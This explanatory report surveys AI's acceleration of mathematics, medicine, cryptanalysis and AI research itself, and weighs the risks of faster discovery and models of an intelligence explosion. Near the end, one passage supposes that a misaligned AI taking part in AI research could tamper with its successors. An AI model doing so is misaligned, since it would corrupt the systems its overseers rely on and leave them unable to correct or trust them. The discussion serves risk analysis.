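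The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. Refuting a conjecture with a single counterexample is easier than proving one, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

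AI did part of the work of solving the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof that a singularity can form if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem accepts an answer of this kind, though the case without a force is still open.

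The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. An OpenAI model verified the proof in Lean. The proof uses an approach that two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on the problem with Alpöge, disputes OpenAI's account of who contributed what. A week after publication, Aaronson thought that probably nobody had yet read and understood the whole proof.

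Costs fell quickly. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three results and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. The model failed to make progress on about nine in ten problems, but at these prices OpenAI could afford to try them all.

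Putting the results to use is slower. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical application for any of them. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process sound and images, but he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect practical benefits once mathematicians have understood the new ideas and applied them elsewhere.

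Easy checking does not guarantee rapid progress either. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public records up to August 2026, before the largest mathematical results. Reports of software flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 in about seven months, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics had sped up somewhat. But seven measures of progress in algorithms, including the strength of a chess program and the speed of training a small language model, showed no clear acceleration, even though a computer can score most of them automatically. People may have spent less money on these problems, the problems may suit AI less well, or companies may be keeping their improvements secret.

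### Medicine, where patients take years to answer

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug should block and to design the molecule. The two steps together took about 18 months. The company first gave the drug to volunteers in late 2021, then ran a trial of 71 patients in China. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. These groups had fewer than 20 patients each, too few to establish the benefit or reveal rare side effects.

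In September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if everything goes well. Testing in people would then have lasted eight or nine years, at least five times as long as the AI-assisted design took. Even if AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner.

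Patients with this disease usually decline over months and years, so researchers typically follow them for about a year to see whether a drug slows the decline. Researchers also have to find enough patients. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that AI could make this harder if it produces treatments for ever narrower groups, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from. They also cite estimates that the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation, despite better computational methods, and is now about 2.6 billion dollars. One reason is that a new drug has to improve on a growing number of existing ones.

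Some of the delay comes from money and procedure rather than biology. The first COVID-19 vaccines went from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency use in under a year. Governments paid companies to run steps at the same time and start manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so widely that trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the vaccinated and control groups. Researchers studying slow diseases can copy the funding and the overlapping steps, but they still have to wait for the disease to progress.

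### What scientists use AI for

In the autumn of 2026, three AI companies published large studies of how scientists used their products. All three had a commercial interest in the results, but they also had usage records that outside researchers could not get.

The broadest study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), came from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Scientists use general models like Gemini mainly for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. Saving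 seven hours of a 40-hour week would allow about a fifth more work.

Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) reports that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Participants came from online panels, so frequent AI users may have been overrepresented. The hours saved are also the scientists' own estimates.

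OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists often asked AI to suggest directions when exploring a topic, but when developing a particular research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all the participants had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so this is weak evidence of what scientists in general expect.

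Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and surveyed 528 scientists. The scientists considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, but it made up only 4.2% of sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Data analysis made up 34% and 48% respectively. Another AI model sorted the sessions by field and task. On test transcripts, it identified the right field 83% of the time but the exact task only 69%, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by the developer Park Jung-hwan.

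### How much faster each field could go

The Anthropic researchers also modelled how much more research each field could produce with its current budget in three scenarios. In the first, every scientist adopts today's AI. In the second, AI does 75% of the work that doesn't require physical action, and in the third it does all of it.

| Field | Today's AI, used by everyone | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
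|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | nearly 8 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2 to 3 times | 3 to 4 times |

The limit of about 16 comes from the price of AI. According to *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), the model assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30. The agent needs 0.2 hours to do what takes a person one hour, so it replaces $95 of labour for $6, about a sixteenth of the cost. If the price of AI halved, the limit would double. If prices fell at the rates given in the first section of this report, a figure of 16 would soon be out of date for statistics.

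Cheaper AI would help chemists far less, since they spend about 40% of their research time on physical work. If they needed physical and mental work in fixed proportions, even free AI could not raise their output to more than 2.5 times its current level. The estimate of three to four times therefore seems to assume that chemists can replace some laboratory work with better thinking, but nobody has yet shown how much of it they can replace. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) also notes that the model does not fully account for equipment, materials or the quality of hypotheses.

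A randomised trial gives a less dramatic picture so far. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, though, and many people in the control group also used AI. For data analysis, 35% of them used it, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code. The trial therefore can't rule out large gains from full adoption, but it shows that starting more projects doesn't necessarily lead quickly to more finished research.

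### Ways around the physical bottleneck

If researchers could simulate an experiment accurately, they would not have to perform it. They already use simulations to study how drugs bind to proteins and to predict which battery materials will be stable. But most simulations simplify the real process, and an AI agent searching for high scores may find a candidate that scores well only because of a flaw in the simulation. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to discard weak candidates before testing the rest. Existing medical records can help in the same way, but they often cannot show whether a treatment caused a recovery or whether doctors gave it to healthier patients.

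Better predictions also need better data, much of which has to come from experiments. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of antibodies, whose flexible loops are hard for current models to predict because too few have been measured. In one study of protein design, a substantial share of the candidates that passed screening with AlphaFold 3 failed in the laboratory.

Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments and software plans the next ones, could produce that data. One system, Clio, mixes battery electrolytes, measures their properties and uses the results to choose new mixtures. Such laboratories can work through the night and record failures that people might not write down, but they are expensive and handle a narrow range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that experiments involving animals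 are much harder to automate. Cheaper machines cut the cost of reading a human genome by several orders of magnitude, and cheaper robots would similarly ease these limits, but they cannot make cells divide faster.

AI can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments by choosing them better. In the 100-day project, halving the laboratory work to 20 days would make the whole project almost five times faster instead of 2.5, which is more than any further increase in the AI's speed could achieve. Actual gains have often been smaller. Ding cites a model trained on records of chemical reactions, including failed ones, that chose conditions with an 89% success rate, compared with 78% for human experts. Chemists following the model would need about 12% fewer attempts for each success. The gain could be much larger in fields where most attempts fail, such as drug development, if AI could predict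 which drugs would fail in patients.

Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring an early sign of the outcome they care about. In HIV trials, they can measure the amount of virus in the blood within weeks instead of waiting years to count deaths. But an early sign can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent sudden deaths, until a trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths. A superintelligence might find more reliable early signs, especially for slow processes such as ageing, but researchers would still have to follow patients for years to confirm that the first of these signs predicted the outcome.

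## When faster discovery does harm

Some delays in research protect people. Clinical trials can hold up a good drug for three years, but they also keep harmful drugs off the market. If discovery speeds up and safeguards do not, new knowledge can do damage even when every result is correct.

### The vulnerable-world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of benefit and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but nobody knows whether the urn contains any, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

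Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take a large industrial effort to produce, so only states have built them. If anyone could make one from household materials, and one adult in a million worldwide wanted to destroy a city, several thousand people could try.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make mass destruction cheap or tempting.
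2. Governments cannot reliably stop every small group from using such abilities, and nobody can reliably stop governments.
3. Among billions of people, some would use them.
4. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a comparably severe economic collapse. He does not claim to have proved his hypothesis. The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and the historical record is poor evidence for or against that premise because AI may make discoveries that people could not. Near-total surveillance, one remedy he examines, could produce a tyranny that nobody could remove. The urn analogy also leaves out how one invention can protect people from another.

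### Attack, defence and protective technologies

The same discovery can help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made this argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using software flaws as one example. For illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one. Attackers can exploit a flaw only if they have found it and nobody has repaired it.

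| Chance of finding each flaw | Exploitable flaws if users install every repair | Exploitable flaws if users miss one repair in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Once attackers and defenders can both find nearly every vulnerability, defenders win if the fixes reach users. If the fixes don't reach them, attackers gain from the better tools.

Repairs are much slower in biology. A new virus can cross the world in weeks, while a vaccine needs testing, manufacture and distribution. Defenders also have to prepare for many diseases because they don't know which one an attacker will choose. But the physical bottlenecks that slow medical research also slow anyone trying to make a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons still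 failed. AI that gives expert advice could make such weapons easier to develop, though it would not supply the equipment.

Bostrom has argued since 2002 for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Against pandemics, this could mean cleaner indoor air, better masks and monitoring of sewage for unfamiliar viruses, which all help before anyone knows which disease is coming. A government can pay for these without an international agreement, so the policy is much easier to carry out than a ban. But it is hard to tell in advance which research is protective. Software that finds security flaws is equally useful to criminals, and some vaccine research produces knowledge that a weapon-maker would want. Defences also attract few buyers until after a disaster.

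### RSA and the time it takes to replace a broken lock

Banks, websites and software updates rely on cryptography that nobody has proved secure. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Each key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature. Longer keys are harder to break. American federal standards ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit keys after 2013, but some older systems still use them.

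From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. The record then rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896. Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, set the second record with Claude and idle graphics chips, as Ivezic reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind's agents and the cryptographers working with them found cheaper ways to forge 1024-bit signatures and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure, according to Kovacs in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026).

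That reassurance soon looked weaker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so organisations have to switch to different methods rather than repair a program. The companies have not said which methods are weak. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks and the government's warning.

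Officials see no immediate and widespread threat. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some former government experts think the hurry has more to do with future uncertainty than with any serious break today. Cryptographers have already designed replacements, called "post-quantum" methods, to resist future quantum computers, and the new weaknesses do not affect the American standards for them. But switching to these methods is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their own systems, though they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A hospital or water company, with fewer engineers and older machines, may take much longer.

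Replacing the old encryption does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The American National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed adding the years a secret has to last to the years replacement will take, and comparing the total with the time until attackers can break the old method. Suppose a clinic needs three years to switch and its records must stay private for ten. The last record it sends under the old method has to stay secret until year 13. If attackers break that method in year five, they can read everything they copied in the first three years, even though the clinic has since switched.

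AI can also find such weaknesses before anyone depends on the method. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a flaw in HAWK, a signature method that the American standards agency NIST was considering. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the flaw cut the work of breaking the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had adopted HAWK, so nothing had to be replaced when its designers withdrew it.

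Such a discovery protects people if defenders learn of it first and can replace the weak cryptographic method before attackers rediscover the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their own methods to give defenders more time, but they acknowledge that other laboratories, including foreign ones, are advancing too. The new standards could also fail, as HAWK did. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore treats the ability to switch cryptographic methods quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them.

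### Verified results and understood results

A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. To understand the proof, people also have to know why the result holds, which assumptions it needs and where else its ideas might work. AI has made it possible to have a verified proof that nobody yet understands. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines, or 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes how the Lean community confirmed the logic before people had worked out how the argument went. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first, but that is still about 1,500 pages.

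Being unable to explain why a verified result is true becomes dangerous when people rely on the result in circumstances that the proof does not cover. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the exchange that a Wi-Fi device and a router use to agree on a key, even though researchers had proved it secure. The proof was correct, but it did not model what happens when a device installs the same key twice.

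Without a proof checker, experts can accept a false proof because they think they understand it. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and experts accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A proof checker would have rejected it at once. Even if nobody understands a correct proof, it is safer to build on than a false one that everybody thinks they understand.

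AI can also help people catch up with its discoveries. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, which concerns problems for which computers cannot efficiently find even approximate solutions. Aaronson recounts in *Podcast about the Topic* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, studied the proof with colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and within weeks was explaining it at a whiteboard. He thinks she probably now understands it as well as anyone. Her colleagues included Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, so this was close to the best team anyone could assemble. OpenAI released hundreds of results that month, and few will get that much attention.

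People do not need to understand everything they use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because long experience had shown what it did. A lack of understanding becomes dangerous when people rely on a result in new conditions before anyone can explain its limits.

Outsiders also need a way to challenge a result. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, worry that universities are losing this ability as leading AI systems become proprietary. They want universities to put more effort into judging and documenting research instead of competing with companies for discoveries. Published Lean proofs show the value of openness, because anyone with enough computing power can recheck them. Outside cryptographers have no such way to check the weaknesses announced in December.

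### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee writes that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. The committee feared a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own work. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had already tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000.

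After long debates, the 99-member committee adopted these rules as experiments:

- Each author can submit at most five papers.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are public.
- An author must explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers can all use AI, but must disclose how.

AI can help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

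Submissions have risen sharply despite the limit. The two previous conferences each drew about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but STOC's public list shows 1,665. At three reviews per paper, each committee member would have to write or arrange about 50 reviews. There might have been even more papers without the limit, and it is too early to judge the videos. Even if a video shows that an author can explain a result, other people may not have time to learn it.

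### Researchers who converge on the same methods

If thousands of laboratories ask the same few models which method to use, many may get the same answer, and a better method could go untried. Philosophers of science call this loss of variety an epistemic monoculture. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when it does harm.

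In the main version, 100 simulated researchers each face 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as which animal to test a drug on or which software to screen it with. How well each choice works depends on nine other decisions, so a choice that helps one researcher may hurt another. AI can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful neighbour, asks the AI, or tries changing one decision within their own expertise, and keeps the change only if it improves their results. Each setting was run 1,000 times, and the outcomes were compared with those of identical communities without AI.

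| What the AI recommends | If its ten decisions are independent of the rest | If they depend heavily on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The best performer's choices, for everyone | Better results, mainly at low or moderate use | Little or no gain, and worse results at high use |
| The choices of a random top performer | Better results, even at high use | Little or no gain, and worse results at high use |
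| The best single change for each researcher | Better results | Better results |

Giving everyone the same advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. This did no harm when researchers were converging on something better. When the decisions were closely connected, the advice often did not fit the rest of a researcher's work. Researchers rejected advice that did not help, but each request for it used up a round they could have spent exploring. Skilled communities, where researchers could explore 15 of the decisions themselves, had the most to lose. Uniform advice brought them early gains that often turned into losses because everyone had settled too soon.

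The simulation shows conditions under which a monoculture slows science, but not how common those conditions are in real laboratories. It probably understates the harm from bad advice, because simulated researchers see immediately whether a change helps. It also makes personalised advice look easier than it is, because the simulated AI has complete information about each researcher's work and predicts the effect of every change perfectly. However, a version that made some mistakes performed only slightly worse.

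Even so, personalised advice is a good answer to the claim that AI must make science more uniform. At low rates of use, it preserved or slightly increased variety. It helped most when researchers concentrated on the decisions the AI could not advise on. In real laboratories, that would often mean running experiments, where untested hypotheses are already piling up.

### The survey of early-career mathematicians

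Science also needs people who want to become scientists. In October 2026, three graduate students at MIT published a survey of 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post. According to DeepTech, more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet many paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on ChatGPT's most expensive plan, often because they feared falling behind in publishing.

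Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, sees these answers as signs of a dying field. The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The 70% figure also counts a slight drop in someone's chance of staying the same as a large one, and people who consider leaving often stay. But morale may have fallen further since the survey, because almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results, and the survey came out before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

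If many of them leave, mathematics could lose the people who would have learned to explain the machines' proofs. Training them takes about a decade, so universities could not quickly reverse the loss. AI tutors might shorten the training, and the field might need fewer people once machines find most of the proofs. Much depends on whether universities will pay people to understand and teach results they did not discover. Academic careers in mathematics still depend heavily on publishing new theorems, the part of the job that AI is taking over fastest.

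## How AI research on AI could set the pace

Better AI can speed up every field that uses it, including AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, a term they use even when people do most of the work.

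*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how such an explosion could happen through software improvements alone. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and the copies find a way to halve the computing power each copy needs. The company can then run 20,000 copies on the same chips, and this larger group looks for the next improvement.

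An intelligence explosion needs each round of improvement to make the next one faster. Most technologies that help their own designers do not take off in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and presumably saved Xerox's engineers some time designing the next photocopier, but the effect was tiny and faded almost at once.

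### When the loop accelerates

The idea production function can show when this happens. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured as the work it does per unit of computing, and let R be research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient allows twice as many copies. Replacing R with A, and letting θ absorb the constant, gives:

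growth rate of A = θ × A^λ ÷ A^β = θ × A^(λ−β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. In the second case, new ideas become harder to find too quickly for the extra researchers to make up for it.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. With β at 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the second doubling takes 8.5 months. With β at 1.5, each doubling divides the growth rate by 1.41, so the second takes 17 months.

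| Doubling of software quality | Months if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 1 | Months if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 12 | 68 |
| All six (a 64-fold improvement) | 36 | 72 | 203 |

For the American economy, β is about three if λ is one, so a loop with those values would fade quickly. Software may be different. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency in several kinds of software, which implies that λ is greater than β. They think an accelerating software loop is about as likely as not. However, the software estimates come from periods when research effort grew fairly steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns outside such periods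 as future work.

The formula also assumes that enough weaker researchers can match very good ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to a constant λ, which implies that doubling the number of researchers always helps by the same proportion, even when there are already billions of them. In practice, researchers eventually run out of tasks they can usefully do in parallel.

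However, the formula leaves out improvements in the researchers' ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the process the formula describes a "labour explosion" and suggests that it may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Exponential growth, faster growth and singularities

In the middle column of the table, software quality grows exponentially, doubling every 12 months. In the left column, it grows faster than exponentially because the doubling time keeps shrinking. It shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity, meaning that software quality would pass every finite level within that time.

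Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth does not have to lead to a singularity. Somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The formula leaves out this delay because it treats feedback as continuous. If the generation time never falls below a month, there can be at most 12 generations a year. Each one improves software quality by a finite amount, however large, so quality cannot become infinite in a finite time.

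For a singularity to occur, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new computers, they think twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, then the next in six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years, so the model has a singularity at four years. If the rounds instead took 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

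Evidence of acceleration is therefore easy to misread. If an AI system's measured ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially. But even if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, ability would still be finite at every date. Ord also shows that no finite series of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation's form.

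### Why growth would level off

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and thinks the generation time would probably reach a minimum first. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but these changes alone bring limited improvement. Developing a better training method takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

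Software quality would then approach a ceiling. Ord uses an equation that biologists apply to growing populations:

growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling on A, and k is A's growth rate when A is far below K. The growth rate is 99% of k when A is 1% of K, half of k when A is 50% of K, and a tenth of k when A is 90% of K. On a graph, this produces an S-curve that looks exponential at first, then flattens out.

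Ord describes a plausible sequence in which growth is exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI takes over and shortens each round of research. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally it levels off. It might level off because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, so an explosion could end well short of the most intelligent system that is physically possible.

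The ceiling on software efficiency may still be very high. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computing as a human brain to learn. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency. In the left column of the table, the seventeenth doubling would have to take less than a day and a half. Training a leading model takes far longer, which would probably slow the loop before software learned as efficiently as people.

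AI progress could be dangerous even without explosive growth. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A six-month lead over a rival company would be worth five years of earlier progress, which could be enough to shut the rival out. Governments and safety researchers would have less time to learn from each generation of models before the next arrived. A misaligned AI that took part in the research could also tamper with its successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's worry that rare cases of misalignment could become more common and less understood as AI builds AI.

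### Computing as a bottleneck

AIs that do research need chips both to think and to test their ideas. If they had to test every new training method on a large model, a million of them sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. How much this slows the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. If it is above one, better thinking can make up for scarce computing, and the loop accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. If it is below one, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many AIs are doing the research.

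In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that in the second case an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

The estimate of the elasticity comes from data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. For each 1% fall in the relative price, computing per employee rose by about 2.58%, which is an elasticity well above one.

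The result changed completely when they counted experiments instead of raw computing. Researchers often need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, and those models kept growing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. The companies had therefore bought more computing as it got cheaper, but had also kept paying for experiments as they got more expensive. Counting experiments gave an elasticity of −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

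Neither estimate is reliable. Each rests on 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of how much computing went into research. They assumed research always used a third as much computing as training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, which especially weakens the second estimate because that number is one of the two inputs it compares.

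The better way of counting depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size predicts what will happen at full size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed multiple does not change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the number of experiments once, and extra researchers then run into the same limit. To avoid that limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

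AI could also get more from each experiment by designing it more carefully, or by trying out ideas on a small scale before choosing which to test at full size. People who expect a bottleneck reply that promising ideas still need large experiments. The data from 2014 to 2024 cannot settle this, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that people did all the research in those years, and AI might be better or worse than people at making up for scarce computing power.

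Even a severe bottleneck would allow some acceleration. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, unlimited thinking could only double research effort, so AI progress would speed up once and then depend on the supply of chips.

### Feedback from chips and the wider economy

Chips would soon improve too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that speed one another up. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more artificial researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so a software loop that would fade by itself might continue when combined with the others.

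*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar effect among companies. If they can use one another's improvements, the industry may accelerate even though no company could do so alone.

In one illustrative simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives some further results:

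- If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive at 13%.
- At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles.
- Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods, because chip research has suffered less from diminishing returns.

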